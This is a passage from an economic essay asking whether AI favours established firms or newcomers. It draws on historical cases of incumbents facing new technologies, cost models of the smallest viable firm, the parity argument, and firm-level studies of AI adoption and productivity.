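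Suppose ten established firms and ninety newcomers each try one idea, and every idea has a one-in-ten chance of success. On average, one established firm and nine newcomers will succeed, so newcomers make up 90% of the winners even though they are no better at innovation. If the established firms were three times as likely to succeed, three of them would win on average, and newcomers would still be three-quarters of the winners.

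### New products and old assets

Researchers can avoid picking famous defeats by starting from a list of products and tracing who introduced each one. Rajesh Chandy and Gerard Tellis did this in *The Incumbent's Curse?* (2000) for 64 radical innovations in consumer durables and office products. They counted an innovation as radical if it used a substantially different technology and gave customers much more for their money, and a firm as an incumbent if it had sold the previous generation of the product. Newcomers introduced most of the innovations before the Second World War, but established firms introduced about three-quarters of those after it.

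Because of this reversal, lessons from the early days of electricity or the car may not apply directly to the present. A plausible cause of the reversal is that large firms had built research laboratories by mid-century, and new products had become too complex for a lone inventor. It is hard to say which period AI resembles more, because training a leading model takes more money than almost any start-up has, but a small team can rent one and build a product on it.

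Chandy and Tellis counted who introduced a product, not who made money from it. EMI, for example, introduced the CAT scanner but lost the business to others. They also included only products that reached the market and mattered there, so their list omits failed attempts. Most of those probably came from newcomers, since most start-ups fail.

Established firms can also introduce a technology late, with a worse product, and survive. Mary Tripsas's *Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction* (1997) documents this in the typesetting industry from 1886 to 1990. The first typesetting machines cast lines of type from molten metal. Later ones projected letters onto photographic film, then drew them on a cathode ray tube, and finally wrote them with a laser. Each change made much of the established makers' engineering knowledge obsolete, and their first attempts at each new kind of machine tended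 to be worse than the newcomers'.

However, Mergenthaler Linotype, the leading maker of hot-metal machines, survived all three changes. Customers could use its large library of typefaces only on its machines, so a newspaper that wanted its pages to look the same had a strong reason to stay, and a newcomer needed years to build a comparable collection. Printers also already relied on its sales and service network. These complementary assets gave the company time to learn the new technology. Tripsas's explanation is the same as Rothaermel and Hill's for the drug industry, but she observed it within one industry over a century, so other differences between industries are less likely to explain the result.

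### Slow change without opposition

Even a firm that wants a new technology and keeps its customers may take decades to reorganise around it. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, describes a well-known example, the electric motor. The first central power stations opened in London and New York in the early 1880s. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share did not pass half until about 1920.

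A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long iron shaft, usually under the ceiling. Leather belts ran from the shaft to the machines. The whole system turned even when only a few machines were working, and a fault in the shaft could stop an entire floor. Because long shafts wasted power, owners built factories with several floors and placed machines where the shafts could reach them rather than in the order of the work.

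Factories switched to electric power in stages. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and left the shafts and belts in place, which saved some fuel but changed little else. They then adopted group drive, in which a smaller motor turned a short shaft for a cluster of machines. The last stage was unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. With unit drive, a factory could finally do without shafts, move into a light single-storey building, arrange its machines in the order of production and shut down one part without stopping the rest. David estimated that electrification accounted for about half of the acceleration in American manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s, some forty years after the first power stations.

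David explained the delay in electrifying factories without appealing to resistance from managers. Factory owners had buildings and shafts that still worked, and scrapping them early would have cost more than electricity saved. Power became much cheaper only after utilities had grown, and engineers and architects took time to learn how to design electric factories. Fast-growing industries electrified first because they were putting up new buildings anyway. An established firm that was expanding could build an electric factory as easily as a newcomer could, while a firm with constant sales and a sound old building had the least reason to electrify.

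An executive who visited a factory in 1905 would have found a new electric motor turning the old shafts and saving little money. The executive could not have told from the visit whether the managers were obstructing electrification or waiting for the building to wear out. A company that uses AI to produce estimates but leaves them in a queue for a team leader's approval has a similar arrangement.

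AT&T, the American telephone company, took even longer to replace its operators, who once made up more than half of its workforce. *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation* (2021), by James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, traces the change. Automatic switching dates from the 1880s, and an independent company opened the first automatic exchange in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892. AT&T did not begin installing automatic switching until 1919.

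| | Electric motors in American factories | Automatic switching at AT&T |
|---|---|---|
| First commercial use of the technology | Early 1880s (power stations) | 1892 (an independent company) |
| Early stage | Under 5% of mechanical power in 1899 | First city converted in 1919 |
| Halfway | About 1920 | More than half of telephones by 1940 |
| Late stage | Over three-quarters by 1929 | Last manual exchange converted in 1978 |

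In 1910, a caller told an operator the number, and the operator plugged a cord into the right socket. If the other telephone was on a different exchange, a second operator completed the call. Operators also kept billing records, answered questions and dealt with faults. AT&T had built its billing, numbering, equipment and customer service around operators, so a machine that only connected calls would have left no one to run the rest of the system.

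To introduce automatic switching, AT&T had to supply customers with telephones that had dials, devise numbers that both machines and people could use, reprint directories and teach the public to dial. The new exchanges also had to pass calls to and from manual ones for decades, because the company could not convert the whole network at once. Feigenbaum and Gross found that automation began only after the company and the equipment had adapted to each other.

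Even then, automation did not pay everywhere. A few operators could run a small exchange cheaply. In a big city, there were far more possible connections and many calls needed two operators, so the labour cost of a call rose as the network grew. AT&T therefore converted large cities first, and smaller places as equipment became cheaper and local networks expanded. In the 1970s it still connected some calls by hand because automating them was not worth the cost. For the same reason, a firm may sensibly use a technology in one department and not in another.

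AT&T kept its position even though independent companies had automatic exchanges more than two decades before it did. It controlled the long-distance lines and most local networks, and customers could seldom choose another supplier. In disk drives, buyers could switch suppliers with their next computer, and firms that delayed for a few years often did not recover. Slow adoption is dangerous for an established firm mainly when customers can easily leave.

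The car insurer lies between these extremes. Drivers can change insurer every year, but most of the work around a claim depends on the adjuster, much as AT&T's work depended on its operators. AI may take far less time than either earlier technology because it needs no new buildings or wiring. Still, in both cases firms installed the technology long before they gained much from it, so the weak effect on profit in the 2026 surveys would not be surprising even if every middle manager were enthusiastic about AI.

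### The base rate, and the failures people remember

A base rate, the frequency of an outcome across comparable past cases, depends on what is counted, and the main tallies differ widely.

| Evidence | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| King and Baatartogtokh, 77 cases | Cases in which established firms floundered | 48 (62%) |
| Henderson and Clark, chip-printing machines | Generations after the first in which a new firm took the lead | 4 of 4 |
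| Igami's draft, four changes of disk size | Major established makers that moved to the next size | About half |
| Igami's draft, 3.5-inch drives | Makers left in 1998 | 4 established firms, 3 newcomers |
| Chandy and Tellis, innovations after the Second World War | Innovations that established firms introduced | About three-quarters |

Researchers chose the industries in single-industry studies because their turnover was unusually rapid. Christensen wrote that no other industry in history had changed as constantly as disk drives. In effect, he drew his conclusions about business from the industry where established firms were most vulnerable to newcomers.

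The 62% figure has a similar bias, because Christensen and Raynor chose cases to illustrate the defeat of established firms. A fair sample would include the many technologies that established firms absorbed without trouble, which seldom become case studies. The figure is therefore better treated as an upper limit than as an average. It also counts any substantial loss of market share, including some losses that had little to do with the new technology. Christensen wrote that disruptive newcomers displace the leaders "nearly every time", but the experts saw no such defeat in 38% of his own examples.

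Kodak is probably the most famous failure. It was not one of the 77 cases, but King discusses it because Christensen had advised the company and praised its plans. For a time Kodak was the largest maker of digital cameras in North America, with 28% of the market, though people usually remember it as having ignored digital photography. It had invested heavily in the business, but margins were thin and customers no longer bought film, while Kodak still carried the obligations of a much larger company. It filed for bankruptcy in 2012.

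Kodak's rival Fujifilm also made digital cameras, but it relied more on its knowledge of chemicals and thin films, which it used to make coatings for flat-panel displays and other products. By 2017 it was a $21 billion business, and digital cameras provided about 5% of that. Both companies lost nearly all their film sales, so counting defeats by product gives two, but only Kodak was defeated as a company. Fujifilm's story is less famous, but it is equally good evidence of what happens to an established firm when its main product disappears.

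One strategy researcher told King and Baatartogtokh that firms able to compete with a new technology usually adopted it, while weaker firms tended to make what they could from the old business while it lasted. "On average," he said, "managers make the right choices." The tallies still count a firm that gives up a market on purpose as a loser.

An established firm that knows nothing else about its market probably has a less than even chance of losing a substantial share to newcomers. The histories suggest the chance is higher where the new product replaces sales of the old one, as in disk drives, and lower where the firm owns something customers cannot get elsewhere, as in typesetting. The estimate applies to each established firm separately. When thousands of start-ups enter at once, most of the new successes will probably be start-ups, even if most of the old firms keep their customers.

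## Does AI by its economics favour large firms or newcomers?

Large firms have long had an advantage in work such as writing software, answering customers and keeping records, because they can spread its cost over more sales. AI makes much of this work cheaper for everyone, which helps small firms most. Other costs, such as those of winning customers and meeting regulations, may hardly change.

Ania Thiemann gives the case for both large firms and newcomers in the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025), a background note for competition authorities. Downstream markets are those, such as insurance or retail, in which firms use AI but do not build it. She argues that AI lowers a market's minimum efficient scale, the smallest size at which a firm can produce about as cheaply as its larger rivals. A few people with AI tools can now handle customer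 support, compliance checks and sales forecasts that once took large departments. The note cites a company that sells AI agents, which estimates that an automated customer-service conversation costs $0.25 to $0.50, compared with $3 to $6 for a human one.

Small firms can also rent the same models as large ones. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that a Chinese model that scored close to the best American ones costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. Tokens are the pieces a model splits text and images into. If handling a car insurance claim meant reading 200,000 tokens and writing 20,000, the model would cost 60 cents per claim, whether the insurer handled 500 claims a year or 500,000.

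### The smallest firm that can survive

A hypothetical firm runs payroll for small businesses. Each customer pays $500 a year and costs $100 to serve, which leaves $400. The firm also spends $4 million a year on software and administration, however many customers it has, so it needs 10,000 customers to break even. If AI cuts the $4 million to $1 million, it needs 2,500.

Now suppose that audits, registration and legal advice cost another $2 million a year, and AI does not reduce this. Winning a customer also costs $1,000 in advertising and sales, and customers stay for five years on average. The firm must spend $200 a year per customer to replace those who leave, so only $200 of the $400 remains.

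| Costs included | Fixed cost before AI | Fixed cost with AI | Left per customer | Smallest viable firm before AI | Smallest viable firm with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and administration | $4 million | $1 million | $400 | 10,000 customers | 2,500 customers |
| Plus compliance | $6 million | $3 million | $400 | 15,000 customers | 7,500 customers |
| Plus winning customers | $6 million | $3 million | $200 | 30,000 customers | 15,000 customers |

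In the last row, AI still halves the smallest viable size. But a newcomer has to spend $15 million to win its first 15,000 customers, as much as AI saves it in five years. If compliance cost $20 million a year instead of $2 million, AI would lower the smallest viable size by only an eighth.

An established payroll firm with 60,000 customers also cuts its fixed cost by $3 million, or $50 per customer. If competition forces it to lower its price by that amount, it earns the same profit as before, but a newcomer that matches the new price keeps only $150 per customer and needs 20,000 customers to break even.

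The established firm can also cut prices selectively. The OECD cites a warning from Britain's competition authority that firms may use AI to find the customers most likely to leave and make special offers only to them. If the payroll firm gave a tenth of its customers $50 off, the discount would cost it an average of $5 per customer. A newcomer that had to match the discount for every customer it won would lose $50 on each.

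AI therefore favours newcomers where software and administration are the main cost of entry and customers are cheap to reach, and large firms where most of the fixed cost lies in licences, compliance or reputation. AI could also lower the cost of reaching customers if people ask an AI assistant to compare suppliers. In the example, halving the cost of winning a customer would reduce the smallest viable firm from 15,000 customers to 10,000. However, the company that runs the assistant decides which suppliers it recommends, and may favour its own products or charge suppliers for a good position.

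Adopting AI has a fixed cost for an established firm, which must connect it to old systems, clean up its data and retrain staff. A $3 million project would cost $50 per customer for a firm with 60,000 customers and $300 for one with 10,000. A start-up avoids most of this cost because it has no old systems. Small established firms may therefore be worst placed, since they have old systems and few customers over whom to spread the cost. This may partly explain why large firms use AI more than small ones. According to the OECD, 39% of large firms and 12% of small ones in its member countries used AI in 2024.

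### What large firms cannot easily lose

A large firm's records can improve a rented model, for instance when the firm trains it further on past cases. In finance, health care and retail, such records usually belong to established firms. The advantage they give depends on how soon additional records stop helping, and it is greatest where rare cases are expensive. Suppose the cost of car insurance claims has a standard deviation equal to its average. An insurer with 10,000 claims would typically misestimate the average by about 1%, and one with a million claims by about 0.1%. That difference hardly matters when pricing an ordinary policy. But if a certain kind of fraud occurs once in 10,000 claims, the smaller insurer has seen it about once and the larger one about 100 times.

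Newcomers can sometimes find a substitute for such records. The OECD reports that in parts of Africa where few people have a formal credit history, lenders use AI to judge borrowers from their mobile phone use and transactions. This lets small lenders compete with banks without first building up years of credit records.

Large firms can also buy newcomers. AI may reduce what they are willing to pay, because a firm that can reproduce a start-up's software in weeks has little reason to pay for the code. It would be paying mainly for the start-up's customers, staff or licences.

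### The parity argument

Barney, Wingate and Burns predict in MIT Sloan Management Review that AI will not set firms apart. They argue that a lasting advantage must be valuable, unique to the firm and impossible for others to copy, and that AI meets only the first condition because any firm can obtain it. All firms then end up level, which economists and strategists call parity.

The three authors consider what might let a firm keep AI's benefits to itself. They expect computing hardware to become more widely available and skilled engineers more plentiful, and they note that researchers publish most new methods. They think a firm's own data best protects its advantage, but expect this protection to weaken as general-purpose models need fewer examples to learn the firm's tasks.

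Their main example is a group of start-ups selling AI therapists, which perform about equally well because they are built on similar models. The start-up that lasts may be the one with the best arrangements for referring patients. The authors call such remaining differences "residual heterogeneity" and expect them to come mainly from human creativity, partly because AI was then poor at going beyond its training data. GPT-4 was one of the newest models when they wrote, and AI has since become much better at original work. If firms can get original ideas from rented AI too, the remaining differences will depend more on relationships, licences and other assets that are not for sale.

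Barney and Reeves, the latter of whom chairs the consulting firm BCG's research institute, argue that generative AI is "more likely to remove a competitive advantage than to confer one". But they add that AI may help a firm earn more from an advantage that rivals cannot use AI to copy. For example, an insurer with exclusive garage agreements could use AI to handle more claims through those garages at lower cost. Some established firms could therefore extend their lead even if their rivals have equally good AI.

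### What has stopped being scarce

The parity argument requires good models to be widely available, and by late 2026 they were. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, whereas closed models are available only through their developers or licensed partners. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to match closed models' scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model that Willison priced, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

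Other measures give a somewhat longer gap. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, put the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. The private tests may be the better guide, because developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen. Even ten months is short compared with the time large firms usually take to reorganise their work.

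Software is also becoming less scarce. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports using Anthropic's AI, Claude, to translate the 535,496 lines of Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another in 11 days. He estimated that a small team would have needed a year, during which it could not have fixed bugs or added features. A year may be optimistic. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes rewrites that teams expect to take nine months but that take about 18, if they are lucky, because the original program keeps changing.

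Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three files. Next, up to 64 copies of Claude translated the remaining files in parallel. Two other copies reviewed each change, looking only for faults. When they found a recurring problem, Sumner changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. Finally, Claude fixed errors until the new program passed Bun's existing tests, which contain about a million checks.

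Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and had early access to a new model, so an ordinary firm might not have matched his speed at the time. The task was also unusually well defined, since the old program and its tests specified exactly what the new one had to do. An established insurer with a well-tested claims system could replace it this way and remove one of its main handicaps against newcomers. But many old systems have no such tests, and their rules may exist only in the code and in employees' memories. A newcomer can write software just as fast, but has to find out what the software should do in unusual cases.

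### Why firms with the same AI may still differ

Chess can test whether equal access to AI leads to equal results, because good chess programs are free or cheap. *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) followed 112 players in three kinds of tournament between 2000 and 2017. In conventional tournaments, people played without help. In "centaur" tournaments, they could consult a program during the game. In engine tournaments, people chose and adjusted the programs, which then played alone.

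In conventional games, a player whose rating was one standard deviation higher was about 22 percentage points more likely to win. When programs were involved, playing skill and program strength made almost no difference. New programs had an edge only briefly. After DeepMind's AlphaZero, which used neural networks, beat the leading free program, an open-source version of the same approach appeared within months. So far, the results support the parity argument.

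Some people were better than others at working with chess programs. They chose a suitable program, adjusted its settings to exploit an opponent's weaknesses and built databases of possible moves. A player one standard deviation better at this was 7.6 percentage points more likely to win a centaur game, in which people play with the help of programs. Strong chess players were no better at it than weaker ones. The researchers could not fully explain how people improved the programs' play, perhaps because players kept their methods secret, which also makes the skill hard to copy.

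The new advantage was only about a third as large as the old one. The share of draws also rose from 39% in conventional games to 54% in centaur games and 77% in engine games, so equal access brought results closer together. The evidence on engine tournaments is thin, with only 122 games in the main analysis. Firms have more ways to differ than chess players do, since they can change what they sell and whom they serve. If the finding carries over to business, an insurer's most experienced adjusters will not necessarily be the best at using AI, and established firms will lose part of the value of their experience.

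In *Competitive Advantages Through Artificial Intelligence*, the management scholar Ayenda Kemp accepts that rivals can copy AI easily, but argues that a firm can make its own use of AI hard to copy in three ways. It can choose which of its own experiences the AI learns from ("grounding"). It can influence what its competitors' AI learns from ("bounding"). For instance, an insurer could refuse to let a software vendor use its repair bills to improve a product that other insurers also buy. Finally, a firm can keep adjusting the AI and the work around it to suit each other ("recasting").

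Kemp illustrates AI that does not fit its firm with a budget airline's system that correctly works out that a customer would pay $2,000 for a short flight. Charging that price would damage the airline's reputation for low fares. Current models can follow a written instruction to avoid such offers, but a rival could write the same instruction. Recasting should be harder to copy because it involves many people and routines. At the insurer, it might mean moving the fraud check or changing who approves payments, and middle managers control most of those arrangements.

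Kemp presents a theory without testing it. Moser, Glaser and Lindebaum (2024), in *Taking Situatedness Seriously in Theorizing About Competitive Advantage Through Artificial Intelligence*, object that he overlooks how AI could damage a firm's advantage. An insurer might, for example, stop training adjusters and later find that nobody can recognise the model's mistakes. Costa, Aparício and Aparício (2026), in *Democratizing Generative AI for Sustainable Competitive Advantage*, also present no data of their own. They argue that the advantage depends on how well ordinary employees use AI. If Kemp and Costa's group are right, size alone will not decide who benefits, since a large firm may have more to learn from but also more routines to change.

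### What the AI suppliers could take

AI suppliers could charge enough to keep the savings, as in the car insurance example, and this would also raise the smallest viable size for a firm. Suppose, after prices have fallen, AI suppliers begin charging payroll firms $50 per customer and the firms cannot pass the charge on. The amount left from each customer drops from $150 to $100, and the smallest viable firm grows from 20,000 customers to 30,000, the same as before AI.

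Open-weight models limit such charges. If running one cost $1 million a year, a payroll firm with more than 20,000 customers would spend less by running its own than by paying a supplier $50 per customer. Smaller firms could rent the same model from a company that serves many clients. Suppliers therefore have the most pricing power over work that only the newest closed models can do. The newsletter Interconnects says that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, while open models sharply cut the cost of tasks once they can do them. By this reasoning, routine payroll and claims work should soon become cheap.

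Suppliers could also earn more by making it hard for customers to leave. The OECD warns that companies that control both AI models and cloud computing could sell the two together, restrict access or favour their own products. The warning was mostly about the future, since there were very few such competition cases in November 2025.

An AI supplier can most easily enter its customers' markets where the product is mostly the model, as with coding and writing tools, because it needs few other assets to compete. It can also buy software that its customers rely on. In December 2025, Anthropic bought Bun, which its coding tool, Claude Code, and a competing tool, OpenCode, both run on. This gives Anthropic influence over software its competitor needs, although owning Bun is not evidence of misuse. Car insurance is much harder to enter, since an AI supplier would need the same assets as any other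 newcomer. It would probably earn more by selling AI to every insurer than by competing with them.

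## Are established firms that adopt AI pulling ahead?

Some firms have now used AI long enough for economists to compare them with other firms. Such evidence is needed because economic reasoning alone cannot settle whether AI favours large firms or newcomers. The most detailed comparison covers American factories, where many adopters became less productive before they began to grow, a pattern known as the J-curve.

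### Why productivity can fall first

The J-curve is named after the shape of a graph of productivity over time. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described it in 2021 for general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which most industries can use. Firms have to redesign their work to use these technologies, as factories did for electric motors, and this costs money long before it brings any in.

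Suppose a claims office has 100 adjusters who each settle 1,000 claims a year. The insurer takes 20 of them off claims to redesign the work around AI. The other 80 settle 80,000 claims, so output per employee falls by 20%. Part of that fall is a measurement error, because the new process the 20 are building isn't counted as output. If the remaining 80 also have to check the software's estimates by hand and manage only 700 claims each, the office settles 56,000 claims, and the further loss of 24,000 is real. If the finished process lets the same 100 people settle 150,000 claims a year, the office will be 50% more productive than it was before the redesign.

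The effect on competition depends on whether old firms suffer a deeper fall than young ones. If the fall is equally deep for both, established firms that start early will start to gain sooner, and newcomers will face cheaper and more experienced rivals. If old firms fall further, adoption will narrow their lead.

### Early adopters in American factories

McElheran, Yang and colleagues, including Brynjolfsson, looked for a J-curve in US Census Bureau records in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), a preliminary draft. They helped the bureau write questions on AI for a 2021 survey of factories. Respondents, usually plant managers, reported whether their plants used AI for tasks such as quality control, maintenance and sales forecasting, and whether they used technologies such as machine vision. About 23% of American plants used some AI. The survey predates ChatGPT, so this AI mostly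 inspected parts, predicted breakdowns or guided machines.

The researchers combined the answers into an index of AI use. They reported results per standard deviation, a measure of how far plants typically lie from the average. Their main sample had about 28,500 plants. For a second sample, they followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017, then tracked their growth to 2021.

A plant one standard deviation higher on the index of AI use had about 10% more value added, which is roughly sales minus the cost of materials and other purchases, but the difference disappeared when the researchers compared plants of similar size in the same industry. When they also accounted for management, workforce skills and the value of machinery and buildings, the heavier user of AI was 1.33% less productive. Simple comparisons of adopters and non-adopters can therefore overstate the benefits of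 AI, because big plants both produce more and use more AI.

Comparing each firm with its own past removes the effect of lasting differences between firms, such as a good location. The researchers assumed that almost no manufacturer used AI in 2012 and measured changes by 2017. An increase in AI adoption of one standard deviation left a firm about 2% less productive than it would otherwise have been.

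Neither comparison fully accounts for managers choosing whether to adopt AI. A plant might adopt it because it is in trouble, or because it has the resources to experiment. An instrumental-variable estimate tries to get around this by using a factor that makes some plants more likely to adopt AI but does not otherwise affect their productivity. McElheran and colleagues used whether managers named a lack of AI expertise as something that had held back AI at their plant. About 12% did. Plants whose managers did not name it scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on the AI index, and their output per worker was about 6% lower.

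If AI is the only link between the two differences, an increase of 0.083 standard deviations in AI use reduced these plants' output per worker by 6%. A full standard deviation is 12 times as large and implies a fall of 54%, because percentage losses compound. When the researchers also accounted for machinery and buildings, the estimated loss was 44%.

The 44% figure applies only to plants that adopted AI because they had the expertise. The method cannot measure AI's effect on plants that would have adopted it, or not adopted it, regardless of expertise. McElheran and colleagues estimate that the plants it does cover made up about 3% of the sample. These plants were more likely than average to belong to a company with several plants, but 60% less likely to be highly digitised and only about half as likely to share a site with headquarters, so they probably had less data and less help. The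 researchers found no significant loss at plants whose managers reported using AI widely. Those managers had presumably been keener on AI from the start.

Multiplying by 12 also magnifies any mistake. A manager who can say what expertise a plant lacks may simply be better informed and run a better plant. If such plants were 1% more productive for that reason, the estimated loss would be about 12% too large. The researchers checked two groups in which expertise did not predict AI use, workshops that make custom orders and firms with a single plant, and found no significant link between expertise and productivity. But these estimates are too imprecise to rule out a gap as large as 6%. An initial loss is fairly credible because it appears with several methods, but its size among marginal adopters is much less certain.

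The marginal adopters' losses seem real rather than an artifact of accounting. Using the same method, McElheran and colleagues estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use raised a plant's inventory of unfinished goods by $2.9 million, increased its robots by about half and cut its workforce by more than 40%. It also cost the plant about $11 million in profit, as much as the average plant earned.

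### Why older plants lost more

The losses were almost entirely at plants that were at least 25 years old. Productivity fell by an estimated 68% among marginal adopters of that age, while younger plants had no significant loss. The average plant in the sample was almost 29 years old, so the older group was sizable.

Age also mattered in the sample of 55,000 firms, though the effects were much smaller. The table uses McElheran and colleagues' estimates to calculate the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use for firms of four ages.

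| Age of firm | Effect on productivity, 2012–17 | Effect on sales growth over 2017–21 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | +3.0% | +1.9 points |
| 10 years | +0.8% | +1.2 points |
| 25 years | −2.0% | +0.4 points |
| 50 years | −4.0% | −0.2 points |

By these estimates, AI at first reduced productivity in firms older than about 13 years, but by 2021 it had helped sales growth in most firms younger than about 40 years. Across firms of all ages, using one standard deviation more AI in 2017 was associated with 0.8% more employment growth over the next four years, while total manufacturing employment fell by 1.5%.

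The later gains are less certain than the early losses. Early adopters' output per worker grew only about 0.3% more than other firms' over the four years, which recovers less than a fifth of a 2% loss. McElheran and colleagues could not tell when the average adopter breaks even. Their growth figures also leave out firms that closed before 2021, including any that failed because of the early losses.

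The researchers attribute the age effect mainly to AI displacing structured management practices, which are routines for setting targets, monitoring production and reviewing results. In one American car plant, for example, workers wrote problems on whiteboards so that a fault one person noticed could be fixed for everyone doing the same job. Old plants have had more time to build up knowledge in this form. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI lowered old plants' structured management score by 0.83 standard deviations. Non-managers reviewed performance figures less often and were less aware of production targets.

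McElheran and colleagues estimated the effect of losing these practices from an earlier experiment in Indian factories, which had measured how much such practices raise productivity. They concluded that the loss would cut productivity by 32%, which they describe as about half of the 68% fall. But percentage losses compound, so a plant that has lost 32% must lose more than half of what remains to reach a total of 68%. Measured that way, the lost practices explain only about a third of the fall. The rest may come from other kinds of lost experience, such as the knowledge of workers who left.

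Henderson and Clark found a similar problem among makers of chip-printing machines, whose habits suited an older arrangement of the work. But the factories that adopted AI also gave up habits that were still useful. An old plant might therefore lose less by keeping its daily reviews when it installs AI, although the researchers did not test this.

Firms that put more emphasis on new products and new markets lost significantly less at first, but emphasizing low cost did not reduce early losses. An insurer that wants AI only to shrink its claims department is more like the firms that emphasized low cost.

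### Gains at sister plants

Large companies had an advantage over single-plant companies that the results by age do not show. When other plants in the same company used more AI, output per worker rose by about 40%, even at plants that had not adopted it. McElheran and colleagues suggest that what an AI system learns in one factory can be useful in others at little extra cost.

However, this 40% comes from the same kind of calculation as the 44% loss, with the number of other plants with AI expertise as the nudge, so it needs the same caution. It was also too small to offset the estimated loss at a plant that adopted AI itself. Still, a company with many sites can choose where to take the loss. An insurer with ten regional claims offices could rebuild one around AI and give the other nine only the methods that worked.

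McElheran and colleagues conclude that AI in manufacturing does not favour established firms over newcomers. Established firms are usually old and have many plants. In the study, age made the early losses from adopting AI worse, but having many plants brought gains, so a young company with several plants would have been best placed.

### The growth of large listed companies

Earlier research on listed companies had suggested that AI strengthens firms that are already strong. *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) used online CVs to measure how many AI specialists each American listed company employed from 2010 to 2018. Its main analysis covered about 1,000 companies outside the technology sector. A company whose share of AI specialists grew by one standard deviation more than average had 19.5% more sales, 18.1% more employees and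 a 22.3% higher market value by 2018.

The benefits depended on company size. Among the smallest third, the link between AI specialists and sales growth was about zero once the researchers allowed for other differences. It was about 18% in the middle third and 20% in the largest. Industries that hired more AI specialists also became more concentrated, by 120 to 180 points on a scale where five equal-sized firms would score 2,000.

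Babina and colleagues tested whether AI caused the growth. Companies that hired AI specialists had not been growing faster beforehand, and their sales rose only two to three years later. Companies that had long recruited from universities strong in AI research also grew faster in the 2010s, but not before. The companies grew by launching products, but their sales per worker did not rise. Each standard-deviation increase in AI hiring came with about 13% more trademarks and 23% more product patents.

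These results cover the 2010s, when a company that wanted AI usually had to hire scarce specialists and train models on its own data. Large companies had more of both. A small insurer can now rent a model for its claims work, so the barrier that held back the smallest third is lower. The smallest listed companies are also established firms, so the comparison is weak evidence about start-ups.

Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, found that AI investment was associated with faster productivity growth in recent years but not over the previous decade. Long (2026), in *Firms Investing More in AI Experienced Roughly One Additional Percentage Point*, found that firms whose share of AI workers grew by one standard deviation more had 6.2 points more growth in sales per worker between 2018 and 2024. A J-curve predicts a delay between investment and productivity gains, but AI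 also improved greatly over the period, and that alone might explain the change.

Babina, He and Jiang attribute the gains to organisation capital, the lasting knowledge a firm holds in its systems, data and ways of working. About 58% of AI jobs helped to build it, compared with 31% of other jobs. Babina reports in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* that the gains were especially strong at firms that began with less organisation capital. This fits the factory results, since a firm with few good routines has less to lose when AI replaces them. The finding also suggests that AI can help weaker established firms catch up with stronger ones.

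European results are mixed. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI raises output per worker by 4% without reducing employment, with the gains mostly in medium-sized and large firms. In Ireland, *Artificial Intelligence and Firm-Level Productivity* (Siedschlag and Duran, 2025) found that average gains were small, delayed and short-lived. They were larger and lasted longer where firms used AI for particular purposes, such as marketing or automating workflows.

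The benefits of adopting AI do not always depend on a firm's size. In *AI and Productivity*, Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026) counted firms as adopters from the date they installed AI products, and found that adopters later filed more patents than other firms. This effect was not concentrated among larger firms, possibly because buying an AI product requires fewer specialists than building one.

### Users and developers of AI

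A firm can grow faster without being able to charge more than its rivals. *Competition in the age of AI* (2026), by Calligaris and colleagues at the OECD, examines market power directly, using several datasets on individual firms. They found no significant increase in market power among firms that adopted non-generative AI. But markups grew faster among firms that patented AI, particularly in information and communication technology, where AI is often the product itself. Sales also tended to be more concentrated in markets where a few firms did most of the AI innovation.

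This fits the argument that a tool anyone can buy will not give its buyers an advantage. It also suggests that some of AI's gains go to the firms that develop it. Investors seem to expect this. David, de Souza and Schommer (2026), in *Firm Growth from the Artificial Intelligence Boom*, studied 30 years of AI patents and found significant stock market responses to them. However, a rising markup is weak evidence of market power in software, where most costs are fixed.

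The companies that build AI may not keep their positions either. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that the price of language models, after adjusting for quality, fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Companies stayed among the best in performance for the price for only a few months. The OECD still expects the risks to competition to grow, because a few companies control the chips and cloud computing that developers need.

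Studies disagree in large part because researchers counted different things as AI. Babina (2026) points out that some data cover the invention of AI and others its use, and that some cover systems a firm builds and others those it buys. An insurer that hires 50 specialists to build a pricing model and one that buys AI software to process claims have both adopted AI, but a count of AI specialists mostly picks up the first.

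| Study | Firms and period | What counted as AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McElheran and colleagues | American manufacturers, 2012–21 | Use in production | Early losses, mostly at older firms, then growth |
| Babina and colleagues (2024) | American listed firms, 2010–18 | AI specialists on the staff | Growth at larger firms, no productivity gain |
| Babina, He and Jiang | American listed firms, mainly 2018–24 | AI specialists on the staff | Higher productivity growth |
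| Aldasoro and colleagues | European firms | Adoption of AI | 4% more output per worker, mainly at medium and large firms |
| *Competition in the age of AI* | Firms in several sets of data | Use of non-generative AI, and AI patents | No significant rise in market power for users, faster markup growth for patent holders |

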